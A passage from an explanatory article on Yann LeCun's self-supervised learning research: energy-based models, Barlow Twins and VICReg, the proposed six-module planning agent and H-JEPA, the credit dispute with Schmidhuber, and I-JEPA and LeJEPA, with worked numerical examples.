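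The difficulty with contrastive methods is choosing the wrong answers to train on, since the loss raises the energy only at those points. If an energy function needed shaping at three points along each dimension, it would need 9 points in two dimensions, 59,049 in ten and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ in a hundred. LeCun argued in 2022 that the number of points may grow exponentially with dimension in the worst case, and this was his main reason for rejecting contrastive methods. *Self-supervised learning* (2021), a Meta AI post he wrote with his FAIR colleague Ishan Misra, adapted Tolstoy's line about unhappy families to explain that one image can differ from another in many ways.

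Real images are far from the worst case, though, because they make up only a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations. Contrastive methods had produced good image encoders by 2020, but they generally needed many wrong pairs.

Regularised methods instead limit how much of the space can have low energy. In the example of the car at the fork, *z* has only two values, so at most two positions can have zero energy. If *z* could stand for any position, the model could copy the observed position into *z*, and every *y* would have zero energy. Designers can prevent this by limiting *z* to a few values or dimensions, or by adding random noise to it. With two encoders, the equivalent is to make the representations carry as much information about their inputs as possible, so that different inputs can't all have the same representation.

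### From signatures to a cake

The model with two encoders is older than the 2006 tutorial. In 1993 LeCun and several colleagues used a siamese network, two copies of one network with the same parameters, to check signatures. Training moved the representations of two genuine signatures by the same person closer together and moved the representation of a forgery further away. In 2005 Sumit Chopra, Raia Hadsell and LeCun applied the idea to faces.

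The tutorial placed these networks in the same framework as many methods for recognising speech and handwriting. It favoured approaches that avoid normalisation, but one of the practical successes it covered, a commercial system for reading bank cheques, had been trained by ordinary probabilistic methods.

Ten years later LeCun gave a keynote at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its abstract, NeurIPS's *Predictive Learning*, states that the main technical difficulty is that the world is only partly predictable. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), he compared intelligence in the talk to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. He later replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" because the data do provide right answers.

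Kinds of training can be compared by how much information they provide. According to LeCun (2019), reinforcement learning gives a few bits for some examples, and human labels give between 10 and 10,000 bits each. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) puts self-supervised learning at millions of bits per example. For example, choosing among 1,000 equally likely labels takes about 10 bits, while a photograph stored as 150,528 numbers of 8 bits each contains about 1.2 million bits.

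But many of those bits describe leaves and carpet textures, which LeCun later wanted his models to ignore, so the raw count greatly exaggerates self-supervised learning's advantage. Reinforcement learning, the cherry on the cake, has also mattered more than the image suggests, since it turned ordinary language models into reasoning models. The order of training has held up better, as developers still usually begin with self-supervised learning and add the other methods afterwards.

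LeCun was less sure how to do self-supervised learning. In his January 2017 slides, he called adversarial training the key to prediction under uncertainty. In this method, one network generates images and another learns to tell them from real ones. By May 2021, he had concluded that such networks made nice images but had not succeeded at learning representations.

By then FAIR had gone back to siamese networks, which became popular again from late 2019. Its MoCo and PIRL models were contrastive, while SwAV sorted images into groups and learned to predict the group of one version of an image from another version. In March 2021 FAIR released SEER, a billion-parameter network trained with SwAV on a billion public Instagram images. After further training with labels, it correctly classified 84.2% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. This result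 indicated that self-supervised learning could work on images that nobody had labelled or carefully selected.

### Barlow Twins

In *Barlow Twins*, Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021) found a way to train a siamese network without mismatched pairs. They named the method after the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed in 1961 that the brain recodes redundant sensory signals into independent parts.

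The method makes two distorted versions of each photograph by cropping it, changing its colours or blurring it. An encoder turns each version into a representation of 2,048 numbers, and a second network, the projector, turns that into a vector of 8,192 numbers. Over a batch of images, the method calculates Cᵢⱼ, the correlation between number *i* in the vectors for the first versions and number *j* in the vectors for the second. The loss is

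L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

The first term pushes each number's correlation with its counterpart towards 1. A constant has no variation to correlate, so the number must change from image to image, but it must stay much the same when an image is cropped or recoloured.

The second term pushes the correlations between different numbers towards zero. Without it, all 8,192 numbers could record the same fact, such as whether the picture is mostly green. The researchers set the second term's weight, λ, at 0.005. The weight needs to be small because the second term adds up about 67 million correlations, compared with 8,192 in the first.

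After training, the researchers discarded the projector, froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on its representations. In a shorter training run, the full loss gave 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 57.3% for the first term alone and 0.1% for the second alone, which is no better than guessing. The method worked almost as well with batches of 256 images as with larger ones, whereas SimCLR, a contrastive method, lost about 4 percentage points at that size.

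Barlow Twins performed worse when the researchers removed some of the distortions. The distortions determine what the encoder learns to ignore, and people choose them, so people still make some of the decisions that self-supervised learning was supposed to automate. An encoder trained to ignore colour changes, for example, may be poor at telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

### VICReg

Two months later, Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, split the work among three terms. The name stands for variance-invariance-covariance regularisation. If Z and Z′ are the projected vectors for the two versions of a batch, the loss is

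L = λ s(Z, Z′) + μ[v(Z) + v(Z′)] + ν[c(Z) + c(Z′)]

- The invariance term, *s*, is the average squared distance between the two vectors for the same image. It makes the encoder ignore the distortions.
- The variance term, *v*, is the average over all *d* numbers in the vector of max(0, 1 − √(Var + 0.0001)), where Var is a number's variance over the batch. It prevents complete collapse by penalising any number whose standard deviation falls below 1.
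- The covariance term, *c*, is the sum of the squared covariances between different numbers, divided by *d*. It prevents a partial collapse in which the numbers vary but repeat each other.

The researchers set λ and μ to 25 and ν to 1. A toy batch of four images, each with a vector of two numbers, shows the effect. In this example, both versions of each image have the same vector, so the invariance term is always zero.

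| Vectors for the four images | Variance part | Covariance part | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | 49.5 | 0 | 49.5 |
| (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows complete collapse. In the second, the two numbers always match, so one is redundant. Only the third row has a different vector for each image.

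The square root in the variance term is crucial because, without it, the push away from collapse would fade to almost nothing as the vectors came together.

Unlike Barlow Twins, VICReg applies its safeguards to each encoder separately. The two encoders can therefore have different designs and even handle different kinds of data, such as images and text. But the extra flexibility did not make it more accurate on ImageNet. Bardes and colleagues compared methods that all used the same type of encoder, ResNet-50:

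| Method | How it avoids collapse | Accuracy with frozen encoder | Accuracy after training with 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Contrastive | 69.3% | 48.3% |
| Barlow Twins | Regularised | 73.2% | 55.0% |
| VICReg | Regularised | 73.2% | 54.8% |
| BYOL | Distillation | 74.3% | 53.2% |
| SwAV, with extra crops | Grouping | 75.3% | 53.9% |
| Ordinary training with labels | Not needed | 76.5% | 25.4% |

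Self-supervised learning helped most when labels were scarce, more than doubling accuracy with only 1% of the labels. The four best methods performed similarly.

DeepMind's BYOL uses distillation, in which one network learns to match the output of another. In BYOL, the second network's parameters are a running average of the first's. Bardes and colleagues wrote that nobody clearly understood why this avoids collapse, and LeCun was still saying much the same in 2024. By then, FAIR's DINOv2, a much larger model trained by distillation, had reached 86.5% with a frozen encoder. VICReg is easier to explain than distillation, but it had no clear lead in accuracy.

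VICReg and Barlow Twins also miss some redundancy because they compare numbers only in pairs. If two numbers are each 1 or −1 at random and a third is their product, no pair is correlated, yet the third adds no information. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) extended Barlow Twins to handle such cases, and *Radial-VCReg* (2026) extended VICReg to push the numbers towards a bell-shaped distribution.

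### What the later program kept

LeCun carried much of this work into his 2022 design. A JEPA's energy is the error in predicting one representation from another, and its training has to prevent the same kind of collapse. LeCun proposed VICReg as one way to do this. The main change was the predictor. Barlow Twins and VICReg make the representations of two versions of an image as similar as possible, whereas a world model has to predict how the representation will change after an action. The agent plans by minimising its cost function, which is also an energy.

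In 2024, LeCun likewise recommended that researchers abandon probabilistic models for energy-based ones and contrastive methods for regularised ones. The ImageNet results give some support to the advice about contrastive methods, since the regularised methods beat SimCLR by about 4 points with a frozen encoder and by more than 6 with 1% of the labels. They were slightly behind BYOL and SwAV with extra crops on the frozen-encoder test, and slightly ahead of them with 1% of the labels.

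### Old losses under a new name?

A sceptic could say that energies only give familiar methods a new name. The 2006 tutorial presents least-squares regression, logistic regression and support vector machines as energy-based models, though statisticians had used all three for years without the term. Zbontar and colleagues explained Barlow Twins through Barlow's principle and information theory. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization*, Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) also used information theory to analyse VICReg, and derived new methods that outperformed existing ones. LeCun was a co-author of both papers.

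The distinction between contrastive and regularised methods is also less sharp than his advice suggests. He has described VICReg as contrasting components instead of images. If a batch of vectors is arranged in a table, Z, with one row per image and one column per component, the squared entries of ZᵀZ, which compares columns, have the same sum as those of ZZᵀ, which compares rows. When the lengths of the rows and columns stay fixed, reducing the overlap between components therefore also reduces the overlap between images. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) includes a version of VICReg whose covariance term has the form of a common contrastive loss.

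In 2006, LeCun and colleagues responded to the objection that energy-based models merely redescribe existing methods. They argued that probabilistic training is a special case of a larger family of methods, and that the others are equally well justified because they aim to find the best answer rather than estimate how likely each answer is. The framework also gave them a way to determine which losses are safe to use with which models. It explained why a loss that works for ordinary regression makes a model with two encoders collapse, a problem FAIR had to solve 15 years later.

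This is a good defence of the framework as a tool for designing models, but it doesn't support the claim on LeCun's 2024 slides that energy functions are "the only way to formalize & understand all model types". Barlow Twins, one of the methods that led to his program, came from a neuroscientist's idea about the senses.

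## How would the proposed agent perceive, plan and act?

In his 2022 position paper, LeCun included the JEPA and the energy function in a design for a complete agent with six modules. Besides the world model and the cost module, the agent has a perception module that estimates the current state of the world and an actor that searches for low-cost actions. A short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for each task.

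All six modules are differentiable, so gradients can pass from the cost back through the world model to the actions. The agent can use these gradients to improve a plan, just as training uses them to improve a network's parameters.

### The modules

Suppose a household robot has to carry a cup of hot tea from the kitchen to the dining room. The configurator sets the perception module to detect the cup and any people in the way, and to ignore the wallpaper. LeCun suggested that if a module is a transformer, the configurator could do this by adding input tokens, much as a prompt changes what a language model does.

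The agent has only one world model, which the configurator adapts to each task. This saves hardware and lets the agent use what it learned from carrying soup when it carries tea, but it also means the agent can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun suspects that people have the same limit for the same reason.

Besides predicting future states, the world model fills in facts that the sensors miss, such as the position of a chair behind a door. LeCun also suggested a separate model of the agent's own body, because how a robot's arm will respond to a command is much easier to predict than how a dog will behave.

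Most actions change only a small part of the world, so the memory shouldn't have to rewrite everything. In LeCun's example, moving a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room changes the records for the bottle and the two rooms and leaves all the others alone. If vⱼ is a stored record and *r* is the new information, a simple update is

vⱼ ← cⱼr + (1 − cⱼ)vⱼ

Here cⱼ measures how well record *j* matches the thing that changed. The new information replaces the record when cⱼ is 1 and leaves it unchanged when cⱼ is 0.

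### The cost module

The cost of a state *s* is the sum of the intrinsic cost (IC), which training can't change, and the critic (TC, for "trainable cost"). Each is a weighted sum of simpler terms:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s)

TC(s) = Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ (these vⱼ are unrelated to the records in the memory). For a robot, intrinsic terms might penalise excessive force, dangerous heat or a low battery. LeCun also proposed terms that reward standing up, curiosity and the company of people. He preferred such objectives to hand-written rules because a rule can fail when circumstances change, while an agent with an objective can look for another way to meet it.

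The weights matter as much as the terms. Suppose the robot can walk past the stove or around the table, and the critic estimates the future cost of each route:

| Route | Energy use (IC) | Heat (IC) | Future cost (TC) | Total, all weights 1 | Total, heat weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the stove | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Around the table | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

With equal weights, the robot goes around the table. If the configurator cuts the weight on heat to 0.2, the robot walks past the stove, even though the heat term itself hasn't changed. The intrinsic cost is therefore fixed only if its weights are fixed too, which bears on whether the cost module could make an agent safe. LeCun wrote that complex adjustment of the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives, including any guardrails, hard to control. He suggested giving the configurator more freedom over the critic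 instead.

The critic is there because many costs arrive after the planner has stopped looking. A robot that plans ten seconds ahead won't foresee that its battery will run out in ten minutes. The critic learns to warn of such costs from the short-term memory, which stores the time τ, the state at that time and its intrinsic cost. Training takes an old state, looks up the intrinsic cost a period δ later, and reduces the squared error

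(IC(s_{τ+δ}) − TC(s_τ))²

If a robot is far from its charger with 5% of its battery left, the critic might predict an intrinsic cost of 10 ten minutes later. If the cost turns out to be 50, the critic's squared error is 1,600. Training raises its estimate for similar states, and the planner then starts to avoid them. LeCun compared the intrinsic cost to pain and the critic's forecasts to fear.

This simple version predicts the cost at a single later moment, so a critic trained on the cost exactly ten minutes ahead could miss a fall after five. LeCun mentioned more elaborate versions that add up future costs and give distant ones less weight. Critics in reinforcement learning work in much the same way, but the reward there usually comes from the environment and the agent doesn't have its formula. LeCun's agent contains the formula for its intrinsic cost and can calculate gradients from it.

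### Planned action: Mode-2

LeCun called deliberate planning Mode-2, after "System 2", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for slow, careful thought. In a very small example, the state is a number that starts at 0, and each action adds either 0 or 1. The agent plans two steps ahead, and the cost of each predicted state s is (s − 2)², so the agent should reach 2 and stay there.

1. **Perception:** The encoder estimates the present state, s[0] = 0.
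2. **Action proposal:** The actor proposes a sequence of actions, for instance (0, 0).
3. **Simulation:** The world model predicts the states that would follow, here 0 and 0.
4. **Evaluation:** The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states, 4 + 4 = 8.
5. **Planning:** The actor looks for a cheaper sequence, repeating the proposal, simulation and evaluation as often as necessary.
6. **Acting:** The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, or the first few, and then starts again from what it now perceives.
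7. **Memory:** The agent stores the states and their costs, which can later train the critic.

With only four possible plans, the actor can try them all:

| Plan | Predicted states | Cost of each state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 4, 1 | 5 |
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 8 |

The plans (1, 0) and (0, 1) both end at 1, but moving early is cheaper because every state along the way counts.

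The agent adds 1 and observes the state again. If the state is now 1, the lowest-cost new plan is (1, 0), which reaches 2 and stays there at zero cost. If the state is still 0, the agent chooses (1, 1) again. Engineers call this cycle of planning, acting briefly and replanning model-predictive control, and LeCun dates its basic method to the 1950s. In his version, the agent learns the world model and part of the cost, whereas control engineers traditionally worked out both by hand. Replanning corrects many prediction errors, but it can't undo a first action that knocks the cup off the table.

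Trying every plan soon becomes impossible. With two actions and 50 steps there are about 10¹⁵ plans. Gradients offer a shortcut when actions can vary smoothly. Suppose each action can be any number from 0 to 1. The total cost of a plan (a₀, a₁) is

F = (a₀ − 2)² + (a₀ + a₁ − 2)²

At (0, 0) the gradient is −8 for a₀ and −4 for a₁. Subtracting 0.1 times the gradient gives the plan (0.8, 0.4) and lowers the cost from 8 to 2.08. Further steps lead to (1, 1).

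A robot can't use gradient search directly on the real world, because nobody can calculate gradients through a physical environment. Without a model, it would have to try slightly different actions and see what happened, which is slow and sometimes dangerous. Gradient search can also fail inside the model if a tiny change in an action makes the cost jump, as when an object is at the edge of a table. LeCun listed other search methods for such cases, including the tree search used in game-playing programs, but didn't choose one.

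### Reactive action: Mode-1

Planning every movement would take a lot of computation, so in Mode-1 a network called a policy turns the present state directly into an action, a = A(s), without running the world model. The agent can have several policies working at once, so it could walk by reflex while it plans how to get through a crowded room.

The agent can train a policy on its own plans. It first uses Mode-2 to find the best action ǎ[t] for each state, then adjusts the policy to reduce the difference D(ǎ[t], A(s[t])). In the number world, planning gives the action 1 at states 0 and 1, and the action 0 at state 2. A policy trained on these examples learns to add 1 until it reaches 2 and then stop. The policy can also supply the first guess for later planning, which shortens the search. LeCun likened the process to compiling a skill. Something similar happens when learner drivers no longer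 have to think about the clutch.

The trained policy acts faster than a planner but adapts less easily. If the target moves from 2 to 5, a planner needs only the new cost function, but the policy will still stop at 2 until the configurator adjusts it or it gets more training. The agent also takes a Mode-1 action without the cost module scoring its predicted result, so a guardrail can influence that action only through the plans that trained the policy.

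### Planning at several levels

People plan a trip to work in broad steps, not as a sequence of muscle movements. In LeCun's example, a commuter plans to drive to the station and catch a train. Driving to the station requires leaving the house, which requires standing up and walking to the door. The commuter can work out the details of each movement later, after seeing what is in the way.

LeCun's hierarchical JEPA, or H-JEPA, stacks one JEPA on another to make such plans possible. The lower one keeps detailed representations and predicts a short way ahead. The upper one takes those representations as input, discards details that it can't predict over longer periods, and predicts further ahead. For example, a driver can predict the car's exact path only a few seconds ahead, but can predict the arrival time for the whole journey.

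Planning starts at the top level, which searches for abstract actions that minimise the cost of its final predicted state. These actions are conditions for the level below to meet, such as "be at the station by 8:40". A cost term measures how far the lower level's predicted state is from meeting each condition, and the lower level searches for actions that reduce this cost. At the lowest level, the actions are motor commands.

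In the number world, subgoals can greatly reduce the search. If the target is 100 and the agent plans 100 steps ahead, it has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible plans. With a subgoal every ten steps, the lower level has ten problems with 1,024 plans each, or 10,240 plans in all. The agent must also search for the subgoals themselves.

But the upper level may set a subgoal that the lower level can't reach, such as reaching 15 in ten steps when each step adds at most 1. LeCun acknowledged that planning strictly from the top down is greedy, and thought it would be better to optimise all the levels together. A blocked road could then change the choice of station, though hierarchical planning would save less computation.

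### Several possible futures

So far, each action has had one predictable result. In reality, the driver ahead may brake for a reason the agent can't see. LeCun listed many other sources of uncertainty, including chance, poor sensors, details that the encoder has thrown away and gaps in the training data. The encoder can leave out unpredictable details that don't matter. For those that do, the predictor takes a latent variable *z*, like the one for the branch at the fork, as an extra input:

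s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t], z[t])

LeCun proposed getting the probability of each value of *z* from the regulariser R(z), the penalty that limits how much information *z* can carry. The formula that turns energies into probabilities applies here too, with R as the energy. If R is 0 for "the car ahead keeps going" and 2 for "it brakes suddenly", and β is 1, the probabilities are about 88% and 12%. These probabilities are useful only if training has made R reflect how often drivers brake suddenly, which LeCun described as the ideal case.

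The actor then looks for a plan that does well across many sampled futures. Suppose staying behind a lorry always costs 3, while overtaking costs 0 nine times in ten and 20 one time in ten. Overtaking has the lower average cost, 2, but its variance is 36. If the agent adds a tenth of the variance to the average, the cost of overtaking rises to 5.6, so the agent stays behind the lorry. Against an opponent, as in a game, the actor can instead search for the values of *z* that would raise its cost most and prepare for those.

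The number of futures grows as quickly as the number of plans. With *k* values of *z* at each step, there are kᵗ futures after *t* steps, so two values and ten steps give 1,024 futures for each plan. LeCun suggested sampling and pruning the unpromising branches. He admitted that the paper had no mechanism for systematically exploring the values of *z*, though people seem to have one, since they alternate between two readings of an ambiguous drawing.

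### Old ideas and a quarrel over credit

LeCun wrote at the start of the paper that other people had already formulated almost all of its ideas, and he claimed priority for none of them. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads. By the early 1990s, engineers were training neural networks as models for control. In 2014, Greg Wayne and Larry Abbott stacked such models so that higher ones set goals for lower ones. LeCun nevertheless listed four things as perhaps his main original contributions: the overall architecture, H-JEPA, its use for planning under uncertainty, and a family of non-contrastive training methods.

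LeCun posted the paper on OpenReview, where researchers publicly comment on each other's work. In the ZDNET interview *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he called it a working document and said he was waiting for comments and perhaps more references. Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote a 6,300-word response, according to Analytics India Magazine, and accused LeCun of rehashing essential work from 1990 to 2015 without citing it.

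In 1990 Schmidhuber described a controller network that plans using a second network, a learned model of the world. He returned to combining reinforcement learning with world models in *On Learning to Think* (2015). His more specific complaint concerns predictability maximisation, a 1992 system he developed with Daniel Prelinger. In it, two networks each represent their own input, and training makes each representation both informative and predictable from the other. DeSegur's *The Eighty-Year Argument* recounts that Schmidhuber called JEPA "essentially identical" to this system in a technical note of March 2026.

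LeCun answered on OpenReview in July 2022 that he didn't want a "sterile dispute" about who invented what. He said differentiable world models went back to early control theory, and that Michael Jordan, Bernard Widrow, Paul Werbos and others had used neural networks to learn world models before Schmidhuber did. In April 2026, after Schmidhuber's supporters had revived the charge over a lecture at Brown University, he added on LinkedIn that "Ideas are a dime a dozen"; in his view, what matters is showing how to make them work. He has also joked that he invented everything, because he wrote f(x) = 0 in high school and every theory is a special case of it, a reply reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX*.

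LeCun has the stronger case on world models in general, since his paper cites the older work in control theory and two 2018 papers that Schmidhuber wrote with David Ha. Schmidhuber has a reasonable case on JEPA. One of the contributions LeCun listed is a family of methods whose representations are "simultaneously informative and predictable", which is very close to the description of the 1992 system. LeCun did credit a different 1992 paper, by Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton, as the first non-contrastive joint-embedding method, so he had traced the idea back to the right year. But a general disclaimer of priority doesn't replace a citation to such a similar system. Still, as DeSegur points out, Schmidhuber's group tested the 1992 system with very small networks and didn't develop it into a controller for agents.

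Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, had a different complaint. *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (Marcus, 2022) set seven of LeCun's remarks from the ZDNET interview beside Marcus's own earlier ones. For example, Marcus had written in a 2018 paper that deep learning needed other techniques to reach general intelligence, and LeCun had dismissed that paper at the time as "mostly wrong". The two men's diagnoses had moved closer together, but they still proposed different remedies. LeCun's position paper cites Marcus for the view that deep learning needs built-in machinery for manipulating symbols, but proposes that the agent instead reason by searching for low-energy answers.

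### What researchers had built by the end of 2026

Working versions of perception, the world model and the actor exist, and several groups have combined them into Mode-2 planners. Versions of the hierarchy followed in 2026. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from FAIR and several universities, used two world models that predict over different lengths of time but use the same kind of representation. The lower level's goal is to reach the first state that the upper level predicts. With this planner, a real robot arm picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere in 70% of trials, while the same kind of planner without the upper level always failed.

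The design closest to LeCun's drawing is *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in October with LeCun as a co-author. It trains up to four JEPAs together, each with its own representations and each predicting twice as far ahead per step as the one below. In a simulated maze, the upper levels kept the position of a four-legged "ant" and lost much of the detail about its legs, as the 2022 paper had predicted. This didn't happen in tasks where everything changed at a similar speed. The system hasn't yet controlled a physical robot. Its predictors take only past states and actions as inputs, with no latent variable for uncertainty, so they predict only one future per plan.

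Bad subgoals have caused failures in practice. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studied a hierarchical planner built on LeWorldModel, a small JEPA, and traced failures to the upper level's search, which reached abstract actions that the training data didn't support.

An H-JEPA planner usually starts with between 25 and 800 action sequences at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) replaces those rounds with a network that proposes plans in a single pass, and then selects the best of several proposals. This is close to Mode-1, but it falls between LeCun's two modes because the agent still compares plans before it acts.

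The cost module is much less developed. In the planners of Zhang and colleagues and *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the cost is essentially the distance between the predicted representation and the representation of a goal picture. These planners have no built-in drives and no critic. A picture can specify where a robot should put a cup, but not that the robot should avoid scalding anyone on the way. The planners also lack the writable memory that LeCun described for keeping track of bottles and rooms.

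LeCun called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal, and it has changed least since. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), including Pascale Fung of AMI Labs, built one piece of it in *World Models with Configurable Perception*. Their system uses a written task description to decide what the encoder should keep, so the same block can be the target in one task and a distraction in another. With eight moving lookalikes added to the scene, it kept about 84% of its original success rate, compared with 42% for rival models. But a person writes the description, and the system doesn't choose subgoals or set the weights on cost terms. The researchers also trained the encoder with a contrastive loss, which LeCun advises against.

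Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose a broader design in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. Its "System M" would monitor signals such as prediction errors and uncertainty, and decide when the agent should explore, plan, act or learn from its memories. They would fix System M's basic rules in advance, as evolution might have done for animals, and they call the design "a blueprint, a conceptual sketch".

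In 2022 LeCun left open how a configurator could learn to break a complex task into subgoals. Zhang and colleagues' planner generates its own subgoals, but only at fixed intervals and only when given an image of the goal. In a task such as commuting, subgoals come at irregular times, and the researchers list training on segments of varying length as future work.

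## How does a JEPA learn without collapsing?

LeCun's agent needs an encoder to perceive the world and a predictor to look ahead, and a JEPA learns both together. Each training example has two parts, such as two regions of a photograph or two moments in a video. The model sees one part, the context *x*, and makes a prediction about the other, the target *y*. One encoder turns the context into a representation, and a second encoder, usually a copy or near copy of the first, does the same for the target. The predictor then estimates the target's representation from the context's. It may also receive some extra information, *z*, such as the position of the missing region or the action a robot took between the two moments. The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the target's actual representation:

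L = ‖Pred(Enc(x), z) − Enc′(y)‖²

If the target's representation is (2, 1) and the predictor gives (1.5, 1), the loss is 0.25.

### Leaving things out

Suppose two numbers describe the next frame of a video. One is the position of a car, which the predictor can predict exactly. The other is the flutter of a leaf, which is 1 or −1 at random. As with the ball that could roll left or right, a model that has to predict both can't get its average squared error below 1. A JEPA can reach zero because its encoder can leave the leaf out of the representation.

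But the loss measures only how predictable the representation is. If the second number recorded whether a child at the kerb was about to step into the road, dropping it would reduce the loss by just as much. If the encoder drops all information in this way, the representation collapses. A JEPA therefore needs some pressure to keep information as well as the freedom to discard it.

### I-JEPA

FAIR's first JEPA for images, I-JEPA, got this pressure from how it trained its two encoders. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, Assran, Duval and colleagues (2023) used vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and give each patch its own representation. A photograph 224 pixels on a side contains 256 patches if each patch is 14 pixels wide.

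For each photograph, the software chooses four target blocks at random, each covering 15% to 20% of the picture. The context is a much larger block with the targets cut out of it, which leaves about a quarter of the photograph's patches on average. The context encoder processes only those patches. The target encoder processes the whole photograph, and the software then takes the representations of the target blocks from its output, so the target for a piece of wheel can reflect that it belongs to a bicycle. For each target block, the predictor receives the context's representation and the block's position, and estimates the representation of every patch in the block. The loss averages the squared errors over the four blocks.

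Only the context encoder and the predictor learn from the loss. Engineers say that the gradient is stopped at the target encoder, because the loss has no direct influence on its parameters. Instead, as in BYOL, each of them is a moving average of the matching parameter in the context encoder:

θ′ ← mθ′ + (1 − m)θ

If *m* is 0.99 and a parameter in the context encoder has just changed from 1 to 2, the corresponding parameter in the target encoder moves from 1 to 1.01. The targets therefore change slowly, and the context encoder is trained on targets from a delayed version of itself.

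In early 2023, a large I-JEPA with a frozen encoder reached 79.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.2% for a network of the same size trained with MAE, a method that fills in missing pixels. A version trained on larger images reached 81.1%, about the same as iBOT, a leading method that, unlike I-JEPA, relied on hand-chosen distortions of each picture. Training the 79.3% model took less than 72 hours on 16 graphics processors, which Assran and colleagues estimated was less than a tenth of the computation MAE needed at that size.

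A version of I-JEPA trained to predict pixels reached 40.7% accuracy with 1% of the labels, while the version that predicted representations reached 66.9% after fewer passes through the data. This is good evidence that the choice of target mattered, at least for recognising objects.

The choice of mask mattered just as much. Hiding random patches instead of four large blocks cut a smaller model's accuracy from 54.2% to 17.6%. I-JEPA therefore still depended on human decisions about the training task, though no longer about colours and blurring.

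Some of the detail that I-JEPA discarded was useful. When Assran and colleagues turned its predictions back into pictures, the back of a bird or the top of a car appeared in the right pose, but fine details and the background varied from one picture to the next. On a test of counting objects in simple scenes, MAE scored 90.5% and I-JEPA 86.7%. The two tied on judging distance, and both were far ahead of iBOT.

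### Why a moving target can work

A toy model shows what the devices do. Let the context and the target each be a single number with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the correlation between them be 0.8. The context encoder multiplies its input by *a*, the target encoder multiplies its input by *b*, and the predictor multiplies by *p*. The average loss is

p²a² + b² − 1.6pab

When *a* and *b* are both 1, the best *p* is 0.8 and the loss is 0.36. Shrinking *a* and *b* together would again lower the loss. Stopping the gradient prevents the loss from shrinking *b* directly.

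The predictor also helps prevent collapse. Without one, *p* is fixed at 1 and the best *a* is 0.8 times *b*. The moving average then pulls *b* towards *a*, which lowers the best *a* again, and both eventually shrink to zero. With a predictor, *p* can settle at 0.8 while *a* and *b* stay where they are.

Still, the loss is zero when *a* and *b* are both zero. The devices make collapse less likely during training, but the loss does not penalize it, and whether a large network avoids it can depend on the learning rate, the averaging schedule and the design of the predictor. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) nevertheless gives this asymmetry between the two encoders a central role in preventing collapse.

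Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, compared the search for such safeguards to "a game of Whac-A-Mole". They wrote that existing methods were sensitive to their settings, that some became computationally demanding with large batches or long representations, and that theorists had mostly explained them after the fact. A low loss could also mean either good predictions or the beginning of collapse, so engineers had to check a model's progress on labelled images, which self-supervised learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

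### The case for a Gaussian cloud

LeJEPA, introduced in November 2025, prevents collapse by specifying how the representations of different inputs should be distributed. The target is an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud of points with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. A collapsed encoder maps every input to the same point, so its output is far from this target.

The argument for this shape starts from the fact that nobody knows in advance what people will use the encoder for. The simplest use is a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. With noisy labels, the uncertainty in each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of the number it multiplies. If two uncorrelated numbers each have a variance of 1, the total uncertainty is proportional to 1/1 + 1/1 = 2. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, they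 still add up to 2, but the total uncertainty is proportional to 1/1.9 + 1/0.1, or about 10.5. Equal variances are therefore the safest choice when the use is unknown.

This makes the cloud equally wide in every direction but doesn't make it Gaussian. To justify the Gaussian shape, Balestriero and LeCun considered methods that label a new point by averaging the labels of its neighbours. If the points are denser on one side, the average is biased towards the labels on that side. They proved that, among distributions with the same overall spread, only the isotropic Gaussian minimises the error from this bias across the cloud.

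The argument applies when the encoder's future tasks are unknown. If the encoder would only ever separate cats from dogs, two tight clusters would work better. The argument also assumes that the representation contains the right information, because embeddings can be perfectly Gaussian and still carry no information about the images.

### SIGReg

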